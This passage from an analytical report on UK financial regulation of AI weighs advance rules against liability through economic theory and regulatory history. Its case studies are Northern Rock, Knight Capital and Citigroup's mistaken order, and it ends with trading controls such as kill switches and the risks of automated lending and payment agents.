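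The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October and a statement on agents in November, but it is disputable whether these amount to the guidance the MPs wanted. The Committee asked what a senior manager must do to be safe from blame when an AI system causes harm, and Rundle's complaint about the October paper suggests that it did not answer this. In larger firms, the FCA places AI with the chief operations function and the chief risk function, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. That limits responsibility to two executives but doesn't establish which of them is responsible for a given model.

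The request for AI stress tests has received the least direct response. In an ordinary stress test, a regulator describes a severe shock and checks whether banks could survive it. A test specific to AI might ask what a bank would do if its main model supplier went offline for three days, or if trading systems at many firms all sold at once. Breeden agreed that such exercises are valuable. She offered scenario analysis to guide the Bank's own thinking, AI scenarios within existing tests of cyber security and operations, and work with foreign counterparts to simulate whether trading agents would move as a herd. Hillier welcomed this as tackling the problem "to some extent". It falls short of the request because the MPs wanted tests that would make firms better prepared, and a scenario that informs the Bank does that only indirectly.

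None of these requests would oblige a lender to test its model before using it, but some British lenders already face a similar expectation. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks and building societies that use their own models to calculate capital to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk and have them independently validated. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the FCA has no direct equivalent for the firms whose finances it supervises, although it expects similar rigour under its general governance rules. Two lenders could therefore run identical models, and only the one owned by a large bank would face an explicit validation standard.

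The simplest demand from supporters of advance requirements would be to close that gap. The EU's AI Act goes further and puts requirements for credit scoring into law. Whether either step makes sense depends on when a requirement set in advance works better than a penalty imposed afterwards, a question economists of law have long studied.

### Paying afterwards or taking care beforehand

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, with safety regulation, under which an authority sets a standard of care in advance. Redress and fines under the Consumer Duty work much like liability, except that the FCA does most of the enforcement. The FCA decided against giving customers a right to sue firms for breaching the Duty.

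Liability gives a lender the right incentive if the lender expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the lender can buy a daily comparison of refusal rates across groups for £40,000 a year. A fault like the weekly-pay error occurs one year in five and costs each wrongly refused applicant £300. Without the comparison, the fault lasts three months, affects 1,800 people and causes £540,000 of harm, which averages £108,000 a year. With it, the lender finds the fault in ten days, after 200 people have been affected, and the average harm falls to £12,000 a year. The comparison prevents £96,000 of harm a year for £40,000, so a lender that had to compensate everybody would buy it without a rule requiring it.

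Society wants the lender to choose the spending on care, *x*, that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of a fault and *H* is the harm it does. The lender minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*qL*, where *q* is the chance that it has to pay and *L* is the smaller of *H* and the most it can pay. The two sums are the same when *q* is 1 and the lender can pay *H* in full.

Shavell named four conditions that decide between liability and regulation. The one that most favours advance requirements in automated lending is a firm's chance of escaping a claim, which lowers *q*. Shavell noted that firms can escape claims when harm is spread thinly over many people, when it takes years to appear, or when victims cannot trace it to its source, as with a wrongly refused applicant. If one in ten victims gets compensation, the comparison saves the lender only £9,600 a year, so the lender won't spend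 £40,000 on it. It would do so only if at least 42% of victims were compensated.

The best reply on the FCA's behalf is that a fine can restore the incentive. If the FCA caught one fault in ten, a fine of about £1.5 million each time would make the comparison worth buying, assuming that a lender with the comparison would escape the fine. That is far less than the £48.65 million that regulators fined TSB. So the argument for an advance requirement depends less on how hard it is for customers to claim than on how rarely the FCA finds hidden faults and whether lenders expect it to find them.

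A firm's ability to pay also matters. A large bank could easily compensate 1,800 people, but a small company with a bought model can now make as many decisions as a large bank, and so do harm out of proportion to its size. Suppose such a lender has £1 million to lose, and its model approves unaffordable loans for 5,000 people, who lose £400 each. The harm is £2 million, and the lender can pay only half. It will take care as if the harm were half as large, and a larger fine won't help because the lender couldn't pay it. Regulators have long accepted this reasoning for banks, which must hold capital before any losses occur.

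Lenders usually know their own risks better than a regulator does, which is an argument against a rule. A regulator that does not know each lender's risks has to set one standard for all of them. If a lender had a simpler model and better data, so that the fault in the example occurred one year in twenty, the comparison would prevent only £24,000 of harm a year and would not be worth its £40,000 cost. A lender that knew its own model could tell whether the comparison was worth buying, but a rule would make every lender buy it.

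Shavell allowed an exception where learning about a risk takes research that no single firm has reason to pay for, because its competitors would benefit for free. Models bought from a supplier fit this exception quite well. A lender that uses a supplier's language model may know less about the model's failures than a public laboratory that has tested it for months, and any tests the lender ran would be just as useful to other lenders.

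The remaining condition is administrative cost. Liability costs little when nothing goes wrong, because there is nobody to investigate. An advance requirement costs every firm money every year. If 500 lenders each had to buy the £40,000 comparison, they would spend £20 million a year whether or not any model failed. On this point Shavell's argument favours the FCA, but AI weakens it a little, because one test covers every decision a model makes, whereas a hundred underwriters would have had to be checked individually in advance. The FCA could also reduce the cost by limiting the requirement to systems that firms rate as highly important, which were only 7% of those in the 2026 survey.

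Shavell's conditions don't all favour one side, and he concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, his companion paper from the same year, finds that the best required standard is lower when firms also face liability than when regulation is used alone. The standard stops firms from taking too little care, and the threat of liability pushes those with greater risks to do more. Applied to lending, that suggests a short list of minimum precautions backed by the Consumer Duty, rather than a rulebook that replaces it.

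### When to settle the answer

Shavell's theory concerns how much care firms take, while Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, studied how the law defines care. *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, officials work out the content before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, much of that work waits until somebody has to judge a particular driver. The Consumer Duty's demand that firms monitor outcomes "regularly" is a standard, whereas a requirement to compare outcomes across groups of customers every week would be a rule.

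A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because officials have to study situations that may never arise. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict how a regulator will later interpret it, and the regulator has to decide each case. Kaplow therefore argued that rules suit conduct that happens often and in similar forms, while standards suit rare or varied conduct.

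Suppose it costs the FCA £1 million to work out how often lenders should compare groups. Suppose also that each lender spends £2,000 reading the resulting rule, compared with £20,000 on lawyers and consultants to guess what "regularly" means under the present standard. The rule saves each lender £18,000, so it pays for itself once 56 lenders face the question. With 500 lenders, the net saving is £8 million.

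When Kaplow's argument about frequent conduct is applied to AI, frequency depends on how many firms face the same legal question and how often it returns because a model has changed, rather than on how many decisions the model makes. A lender that makes 730,000 credit decisions a year doesn't ask a lawyer about each one. It asks once whether the model and its monitoring are acceptable, and the answer covers them all. The theory therefore supports AI rules less strongly than the volume of decisions suggests, though for common precautions the number of firms is probably high enough to justify a rule.

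Automation also makes rules easier to apply. A lender can write a cap on repayments into its software once, and the software will apply it to every applicant at almost no cost. Coding "treat customers fairly" into a scoring model is much harder. Language models can interpret broad instructions, but a lender then has to check how they interpreted them.

Variation quickly weakens the case for rules. If lenders' products and customers differed so much that the FCA's rule suited only 50 of the 500 lenders, the rule would save £900,000 and cost £1 million. Change also weakens the case, because the FCA has to pay for the rule again each time it goes out of date. The FCA's argument about a technology that changes every three to six months is strongest here.

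A single lender may do both kinds of work. Recording which model version decided each case, restoring the previous version when needed, and comparing outcomes across basic groups would look much the same at most lenders. Deciding whether a price is fair value, or how a chatbot should speak to someone who has just lost a job, varies from case to case. Kaplow's argument favours rules for the first three tasks and a standard for the last two.

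The practices of AI agents that act for customers are too new for anyone to know which are uniform. Kaplow pointed out that a standard can turn into a rule as decisions under it accumulate and later cases follow them, and the FCA's published examples already work somewhat like that. Leaving agents under a standard for now would let the regulator learn from real cases before it sets any rules, but some customers would have lost money in those cases.

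## The record of principles-based regulation in Britain

Britain has long experience of regulating finance by broad standards, and some of that experience has been bad. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated almost all of British finance from 2001 until the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority took over in 2013. The FSA put principles at the centre of its approach in April 2007. Five months later, customers of Northern Rock, a bank the FSA supervised, queued to withdraw their savings.

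### What the FSA promised in 2007

The FSA already had eleven Principles for Business, short, general duties such as treating customers fairly. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation* (2007) reported that the FSA planned to rely more on these principles and less on detailed rules, and that it launched the plan with a conference and a paper.

The legal scholar Julia Black, in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), sets out the FSA's reasons. Detailed rules had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable products. Principles would last longer as markets changed, and senior managers and small firms could understand them without reading thousands of pages. Firms would also pay more attention to a rule's purpose than to its exact wording. The FCA makes almost the same arguments about durability and box-ticking in its case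 against AI rules.

British firms liked the plan, although Compliance Week found sceptics who thought the benefits could be illusory. The National Audit Office (2007), which audits public bodies, pointed out that staff would be crucial because supervisors would have to make more judgements. The FSA had set aside an extra £50 million over three years to improve the organisation, including its staff.

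Politics also played a part, because London and New York were competing for international banking business and a light British rulebook was a selling point. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, later told MPs that politicians had pressed the regulator on why it was so intrusive, and had not asked whether it was looking closely enough at banks' business models.

### Treating Customers Fairly

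The FSA's principles were demanding where it dealt with ordinary customers. Its Treating Customers Fairly programme rested on one principle and set six outcomes. For example, firms had to design products for identified groups of customers and could not put unreasonable barriers in the way of people who wanted to switch provider, claim or complain. Most of these requirements resemble those of the Consumer Duty.

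Firms had to produce figures showing that they met the outcomes at every stage, from designing a product to handling complaints about it. They also had to test their own sales staff with mystery shoppers.

During the programme, firms wanted to use customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they had sold suitable products. The FSA refused, because a customer who cannot judge a complicated product may be happy with the wrong one. The same objection would apply to a bank that offered its chatbot's high ratings as proof of good outcomes.

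The FSA supervised the financial soundness of banks quite differently, largely trusting their managers. Black suggests this was partly because retail customers are voters and retail business cannot easily move abroad, whereas wholesale banking could leave for another financial centre.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. It had paid for rapid growth mainly with short-term borrowing from other financial institutions, and relied much less on savers' deposits. In August 2007 it could no longer borrow this way. The BBC reported at 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The next day long queues formed outside branches and the bank's website crashed. It was the first run on a British bank since Victorian times, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury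 Fifth Report*. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

The MPs put most of the blame on the directors and their "reckless business model", but they also severely criticised the FSA, as did the FSA's own auditors. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves To Enhance Supervision* reproduces a press release summarising the auditors' review. The review found that supervisors had not pressed the bank about the weakness of its business model as markets changed, and that their managers had not checked the quality of their work. It also found that the FSA had assigned too few people to the bank and had not made proper use of the information it held about risks.

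The FSA was supposed to monitor Northern Rock on a "close and continuous" basis. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that its supervisors held eight such meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 2007. About eighteen months before the run, an FSA panel lengthened the gap between the bank's major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Black adds that the rest of the FSA assumed the bank was being monitored far more than it was.

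The FSA's board concluded that its philosophy was sound but that staff had applied it badly. It also said that better supervision might not have saved Northern Rock. Bankers who spoke to American diplomats instead thought the failure was systemic, because the FSA's method had never moved the bank into a higher risk category as its mortgage lending grew (US Embassy London, *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock*, 2008).

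The bankers were probably closer to the truth. Missed meetings and poor records are failures of execution, but the FSA was following its own procedure for allocating supervision when it chose to review a fast-growing bank less often.

### Turner and Sants

The Financial Services Authority's *The Turner Review* (March 2009) went further than the internal audit by describing the beliefs behind the FSA's earlier approach. The FSA had assumed that markets mostly correct themselves, and that a bank's managers, given suitable systems and staff, could judge its risks better than a regulator could. Supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had the right committees and reporting lines, and seldom challenged the way it made money.

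Turner thought "light touch" was a caricature, and noted that the FSA had never used the phrase. But he accepted that even where supervisors had met the FSA's own standards, they had not been aggressive enough in demanding changes to risky business models. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the execution was at fault.

In a speech the same month, Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation* reports that Sants called it "illusory" to think that the FSA could operate on principles alone, and suggested a more outcomes-focused approach. He also said that "people should be very frightened of the FSA", in extracts published in Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009).

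The emphasis on outcomes was less new than it sounded. The 2007 paper was already subtitled "Focusing on the Outcomes that Matter", and the eleven principles stayed in the rulebook. Black compares the episode to a product recall, after which the FSA relaunched itself under a new slogan.

The FSA did change its supervision. It set out to hire 280 extra staff, an increase of about 30% in its supervisory capacity. It began interviewing candidates for the most influential jobs in finance, and between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 people. It also fined firms more heavily. The main lesson the FSA drew from its failure was that broad standards need more supervisors, who ask harder questions.

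### Why principles tend to undo themselves

Black had already explained much of this in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), which describes seven ways principles can work against their own purpose.

When a principle is too vague for firms to tell what it requires, they want guidance, and the regulator supplies it. Under the Treating Customers Fairly initiative, the regulator issued so many speeches, policy papers and progress reports that compliance officers searched each one for hints of a change. Firms were free to choose their own methods but often bought similar ones because the same few consultants were advising them. Black reports anecdotes of an "arms race" among firms to install the latest and most expensive compliance systems.

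A general phrase can also acquire a precise meaning that never appears in the rulebook. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, did not specify how many shares a company had to offer to the public. In practice the exchange expected at least 10%, which insiders knew but a newcomer could not learn from the rules.

The FSA tried to limit the pressure that guidance put on firms. When it confirmed a trade association's guidance, it promised that following the text would help to protect a firm and that departing from it would not be held against the firm. The FCA's recent examples of poor AI practice, by contrast, can count against a firm.

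Principles also rely more on a firm's compliance staff, who have to exercise judgement as well as check boxes. Many were unable to do so. In a survey by the accountancy firm PwC that Black cites, 30% of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle. If the staff treat an uncertain duty as one more risk to manage, breaking it becomes an option with consequences to weigh. Black fears that firms will then ask whether they can get away with something instead of whether it is right.

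Firms stop taking a principle seriously if the regulator seldom punishes anybody for breaking it. But if the regulator punishes every wrong guess about what a principle requires, firms demand detailed rules to protect themselves and the principles lose their purpose. Firms may also complain that the regulator is inventing the offence afterwards, as they did in the 1990s when the FSA's predecessor ordered them to review years of pension sales to which it had not previously objected.

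The most fundamental problem with principles-based regulation is trust. Principles work when the regulator trusts firms to look for the purpose of a duty and firms trust the regulator to apply the duty predictably. Principles can strengthen that trust but cannot create it.

### Which conditions failed

The shortage of skilled, attentive supervisors did the most obvious damage at Northern Rock. Before the run on the bank, the National Audit Office had identified this shortage as the crucial point, and the £50 million programme to address it was still new when the money markets froze.

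Senior executives also faced little threat of punishment. The FSA did not fine the chief executive of a publicly quoted firm until May 2008, when it fined the head of Land of Leather, a furniture chain, £14,000 for letting untrained sales staff sell payment protection insurance. It began to pursue senior people at large financial institutions only after the crisis.

The FSA used its trust in large firms in place of evidence. Supervisors accepted these firms' descriptions of themselves, so they treated a bank's confidence in its own business model as a reason not to examine the model. After the crisis the FSA lost that trust, and Black thought the loss might be fatal to principles-based regulation in practice.

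### Did rules do any better?

The best defence of the FSA's approach is that detailed rules failed in the same crisis. American examiners inspected banks much more closely than British supervisors did, down to individual loan files. One US regulator had more than thirty staff on site at a bank the size of Citibank. Even after the FSA's reforms, a big British bank would have ten to twenty supervisors, none permanently on site. Turner found that the American system had been no more successful at preventing bank failures.

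He also noted that Canada, which supervised its banks much as Britain did, had come through relatively well, and that Spain had too, with an intensive approach closer to the American one. Spain's early success was poor evidence for intensive supervision, because its savings banks needed a European rescue in 2012. Turner thought that specific financial rules, such as Canada's cap on banks' borrowing relative to their capital, might explain more than supervisory style did.

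The international Basel rules on bank capital are a better test of requirements set in advance. They ran to hundreds of pages, and preparing for the new version, Basel II, occupied many of the FSA's most skilled staff, who paid too little attention to whether banks could raise cash in a crisis. In June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's own statistical models for calculating its capital requirement, and the next month the bank announced a higher dividend. The models measured the risk that borrowers would default, so approving them in advance did not protect a bank that was about to run out of cash.

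Black writes of the whole range of regulatory techniques that "all of them failed at least once". She also thinks the FSA was arguably not principles-based enough. It had an intensive, outcome-based programme for retail customers but nothing like it for the soundness of banks. Its system for ranking risks did not use the principles either, and the FSA turned to them only when considering enforcement.

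This defence shows that principles and rules can both fail under weak supervision, but not that principles are enough under good supervision. The retail record is harder to defend, because the FSA was strictest there and Treating Customers Fairly still did not prevent a vast bill for mis-sold payment protection insurance. That failure matters more for today's FCA than Northern Rock does, because the FCA's outcome-based rules mainly concern how firms treat customers.

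### The Consumer Duty's first years

The Consumer Duty is meant to fix the weaknesses of the older approach, under which a firm had to treat customers fairly but supervisors decided how hard to press it for proof. The Duty requires that proof, through monitoring and board reports. A lender that doesn't know how its borrowers are doing is therefore in breach even if nobody has found a badly treated borrower.

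Guidance on the Consumer Duty has also grown. The FCA issued more than a hundred pages before the Duty began, and has published reviews, letters and examples of practice ever since.

The clearest early success concerned GAP insurance, which covers the difference between what a written-off car is worth and what its owner paid or still owes. The FCA's figures showed that insurers paid out only 6% of premiums in claims, while some sellers took up to 70% in commission. In February 2024, without waiting for an enforcement case, firms with about 80% of the market agreed to stop selling the product until they could show that it was fair value. But the FCA had also had separate rules on the value of insurance in force since 2021, so the success cannot be credited to the Duty alone.

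The FCA also found that most of the investment firms it surveyed kept some of the interest earned on customers' cash, and that many of those charged a fee for holding the cash as well. In December 2023 it told firms to stop doing both by the end of February 2024.

In both cases a simple figure exposed the problem. Insurers knew what they had paid in claims and investment firms knew how much interest they had kept, but wrongly refusing a loan produces no such figure.

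The evidence that firms monitor themselves well is weaker. When the FCA reviewed twenty larger insurers in 2024, it found that many were still checking whether staff had completed a process rather than what had happened to the customer. Turner had criticised the old FSA for the same habit, but these firms had just spent heavily to comply with an outcome-based rule.

Nobody has yet measured the Duty's overall effect convincingly. It took effect on the same day for nearly all products on sale, so there is no similar group of customers without it for comparison. Firms reported roughly 1.8 million complaints every six months both before and after it took effect, with no clear trend, but complaints are a poor guide because a firm that makes it easier to complain may receive more of them. The FCA imposed no fines for breaching the Duty in its first two years. The largest recent scandal, over motor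 finance commissions, mostly concerns loans made before the Duty began.

So far the Consumer Duty seems to have been more effective than Treating Customers Fairly at getting firms to act on poor value that shows up in their accounts. It is not yet clear whether it can uncover harm that firms do not know how to measure.

### What carries over to AI

Several of the old weaknesses could return with AI. The FSA's supervisors checked that banks had risk committees, and a supervisor today could just as easily check that a lender has an AI policy. In the 2026 survey, AI policies were far more common than ongoing monitoring.

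Northern Rock's place in the FSA's risk ranking did not keep up with its growth. Similarly, a bank might rate an AI chatbot as unimportant when 200 customers are trying it out, and leave the rating unchanged when it is answering 200,000. The regulator would then have a reassuring list that ranked the wrong systems highest.

The assumption that managers understand their own risks is even weaker when a firm buys AI from a supplier. Northern Rock's directors could see how their bank was funded, but managers may not be able to see how a supplier's AI works.

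Speed is the largest difference. Northern Rock built up its dependence on short-term borrowing over years, and the FSA had 31 months of supervision in which to object before the markets froze. Its eight meetings with the bank were about four months apart on average. At the hypothetical lender, a model would decide almost 240,000 applications between meetings, and about 2.2 million if the supervisor returned only after three years. The FSA's meeting schedule was too slow for Northern Rock's balance sheet and would be almost useless for a faulty credit model.

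Northern Rock collapsed quickly, with depositors queuing the morning after the news report, but this followed a long build-up visible in the bank's accounts. A model that a supplier updates overnight may start making mistakes the next morning without any build-up.

One of the FSA's cases comes much closer to an AI failure. In August 2004 five Citigroup traders in London used an electronic program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days. No specific rule prohibited the strategy because the rule-writers had not anticipated it, so the FSA relied on two of its principles. It took away Citigroup's £9.96 million profit and fined the bank £4 million.

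The Citigroup case is strong evidence that a broad standard can reach automated conduct that a detailed rulebook would miss. But the FSA published its penalty in June 2005, nearly eleven months after a trade that took seconds. The penalty could discourage other traders from trying the same thing, because Citigroup's traders had chosen their strategy. Penalties may be less effective at preventing a lender's model from refusing the wrong people, because that usually happens by accident.

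## How much harm is done before anyone can stop it

An accidental fault does harm for as long as it runs, and four numbers give a first estimate of how much:

harm = *n* × *e* × *c* × *t*

Here *n* is the number of decisions a day, *e* is the extra share of them that the fault makes wrong, *c* is the average loss per wrong decision, and *t* is the time to stop, in days.

A larger lender than the earlier one might make 20,000 automated decisions a day, with about 1% of them wrong even when the model works as intended. If a faulty new version raises that to 1.5%, it adds 100 wrong decisions a day. If each costs a customer £300, the fault causes £30,000 of harm a day, or £2.7 million over 90 days.

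Because the four numbers multiply, a lender that makes ten times as many decisions has to stop its faults ten times faster to keep the harm the same. A monthly check that was adequate at 2,000 decisions a day lets through ten times as many mistakes at 20,000.

Now suppose 800 loan officers make the same 20,000 decisions a day, 25 each, and one of them develops the same fault, perhaps by misreading a new form. That officer makes about one extra wrong decision every eight days, and would take 800 days to make as many as the faulty model makes in one.

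The difference arises because the model applies one method to every decision, but people can share a method too. If the mistake were in a manual that all 800 officers followed, they would also make 100 extra wrong decisions a day. The officers might also normally be wrong more often, say 2% of the time, which would mean 400 wrong decisions a day, compared with 300 for the faulty model. The formula measures only what a fault adds, so it supports stopping faults quickly but is not by itself an argument against automation.

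Share trading is the best place to test the formula, because long before the current wave of AI, computers there were making decisions faster than people could check them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written software to take part. This account and its figures come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

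Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 a technician copied the new software to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The new software reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, when customers' orders arrived with that setting switched on, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg, whose check for when to stop no longer worked.

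The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message naming Power Peg, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior people saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected leftover positions from several sources.

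Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working properly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well, and the losses sped up.

The formula underestimates the loss in a case like this because it treats the loss from each decision as constant, whereas Knight's trades moved prices against the firm. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Some other investors trading at the time got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

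The case also counts against relying on deterrence. Knight settled for $12 million (SEC, 2013), about a fortieth of what the fault had already cost it. A firm that bears most of the loss from its own mistakes has nearly all the incentive to take care that economists such as Shavell would want, yet Knight did not have a second person check the servers. It had not anticipated this failure, so the prospect of paying for it could not make the firm careful.

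### Citigroup's wrong box

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the box for the number of units instead of their value. This created a $444 billion order across 349 stocks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives enough detail to follow the order through the bank's controls.

| Stage | Stopped | Still live |
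|---|---|---|
| Trader loads the order | nothing | $444bn |
| Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override | $248bn | $196bn |
| Warnings, which a trader can override | nothing | $196bn |
| Checks on entry to the automated trading system | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions while the order traded | $163bn | about $26bn |
| Trader cancels, 14 minutes after placing the order | the rest | $1.4bn already sold |

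The warnings failed because of their design. The system put 711 messages into one pop-up that showed only the first 18, and the trader could dismiss the overridable ones without scrolling. A final window then asked the trader to confirm a sale of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

The bank's monitoring teams did not stop the order either. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts. Another team missed nearly all of the alerts it should have seen because its software filtered them out. That team emailed the covering desk about 20 minutes after the trader had spotted the mistake and cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

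European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, one of them by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million. It would probably have lost far more if the trading program had sold everything at once. The program was set to spread the sale over the whole day, so most of the order was still unsold when the trader noticed. Slowing a decision down can limit harm, even if the delay was not designed as a control.

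In May 2024 the FCA fined the bank £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. Together, the fines exceeded the bank's loss on the trade. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) treats the London desk's lack of a hard block on total order size as the main failure. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had such a block, which would have stopped the whole $444 billion order. The penalties came two years after the 14-minute mistake, though the regulator had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

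### Limits, tests and an off switch

American and European regulators have responded to fast trading with requirements that firms must meet before they trade. In the United States, the SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. A broker connected to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that would take it, or any one customer, past a preset financial limit. The controls must also catch orders that have an implausible size or price or look like duplicates. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

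The European rules, known as RTS 6, have applied since January 2018 and are more detailed. Britain carried them into its own law, as Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* explains, and they apply alongside the FCA's own rules on algorithmic trading. They cover a trading program throughout its life.

Before release, the firm tests the program away from the live market, including under stressed conditions, and checks that it works with the exchange's systems. It then releases the program with limits on how much it can trade. Every order must pass limits on price, value and volume before it leaves the firm. If the program repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a named member of staff turns it back on. Staff monitor trading as it happens, and alerts must appear within five seconds. If these controls fail,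 the firm must be able to cancel every outstanding order on every exchange at once, a function usually called a kill switch.

Cautious release keeps *n* small while a fault is most likely, an order limit caps *c*, and the kill switch shortens *t*. Testing makes a fault less likely to occur.

British regulators kept these controls within a system they describe as based on principles and outcomes. When Citigroup's bond traders disrupted European markets in 2004, the Financial Services Authority could use only its general principles against the bank. In 2024 the FCA cited two of those principles and a specific rule requiring a firm's systems to prevent erroneous orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority also relied on its own general rules and two specific to algorithmic trading.

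Even the specific rules require effective limits but leave the firm to decide what those limits should be. Citigroup's London desk had a hard block on the order size for each individual stock, but had set it at $2 billion, which the regulators found too high to be useful. The bank later cut it to $250 million. Under these rules, the regulator names the type of control, the firm picks the number, and the regulator can later judge that number unreasonable. This combines approaches that critics and defenders of the FCA often present as alternatives.

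### The rule that Knight was already breaking

Defenders of the FCA's approach to AI have a good reply to this. When Knight failed, brokers had been required to follow most of the market access rule for over a year. If a detailed requirement set in advance did not prevent the best-known accident of the kind it was written for, more rules for AI might only add paperwork.

The SEC order strongly supports the reply. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and decided that they met it. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself went wrong. The written description of the controls was still incomplete a year later. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error that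 nobody noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements in support of it.

Knight also had an earlier, smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its desks used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send out mistaken orders.

But the same order shows that the controls in the rule would probably have worked if Knight had built them. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. On average over the episode, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. A connected limit would have tripped almost immediately, and one a hundred times higher would have tripped in under a minute and a half. Knight is therefore strong evidence that a written rule does not produce a working control,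 but it gives little reason to think the control is useless. The rule had been in force for a year before anyone outside Knight discovered that the firm was missing an essential part of the required controls.

Similarly, Citigroup's controls were poor but still stopped about 94% of the mistaken order before the trader stepped in.

The most recent British review of such controls, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), was fairly encouraging. It covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten checked orders against adequate limits before sending them to market, and at many of them an order in breach could not leave the firm's own servers. Firms generally released new programs slowly and tried them first with small trades. Their self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018.

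The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that some firms had left parts of the rules out of their self-assessments, and some had compliance staff who did not understand the programs well enough to challenge the people who built them. Firms that bought programs from a supplier relied on the supplier's testing, just as most firms in the 2026 AI survey relied on suppliers' assurances. The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and required formal assurances of improvement from two of them.

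Ten firms are a small sample, and they have a reason to be careful, because a runaway program loses their own money. When the lender makes a wrong decision, its customers bear most of the loss. Regulators insist on advance requirements for trading firms, which already have strong reasons to protect themselves, but mostly let lenders choose their own controls, although lenders have weaker reasons to be careful. The best explanation is that a trading accident can disrupt a whole market in minutes, while a bad lending model cannot. That justifies strict rules for trading, but it does not show that lenders need none.

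The FCA is loosening some of its wholesale rules. In its *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026), it promises "fewer prescriptive or pre-emptive checks", though it also tells firms to keep their trading controls robust and says it will keep monitoring algorithms. In July 2026 the FCA proposed moving parts of the related standard for trading venues into its own handbook and revoking another on market-making, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026). Neither standard covers the controls that trading firms must have on their own programs.

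The Bank of England appears to be moving the other way on AI. It was exploring kill switches for AI in trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), published the same month. Business Quarter reported that in November the Bank described the danger of AI agents in different institutions responding to similar information. A switch at one firm would do less against that danger.

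### Which retail decisions resemble trades

A retail decision resembles a trade if it takes effect before anyone can intervene and is hard to undo afterwards. Payments come closest, because a bank transfer in Britain usually arrives within seconds and the sender's bank cannot simply take it back.

Suppose an AI agent pays bills for 50,000 customers overnight, misreads a date format and pays every bill twice. The run might take ten minutes, so by the time a customer complains in the morning, the agent has finished and some customers are overdrawn. The bank would learn what had happened by monitoring outcomes, but only a check made before the money left could have prevented it. A simple check would compare the number of payments about to go out with the number of bills received. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking this kind of comparison between the orders entering and leaving its router.

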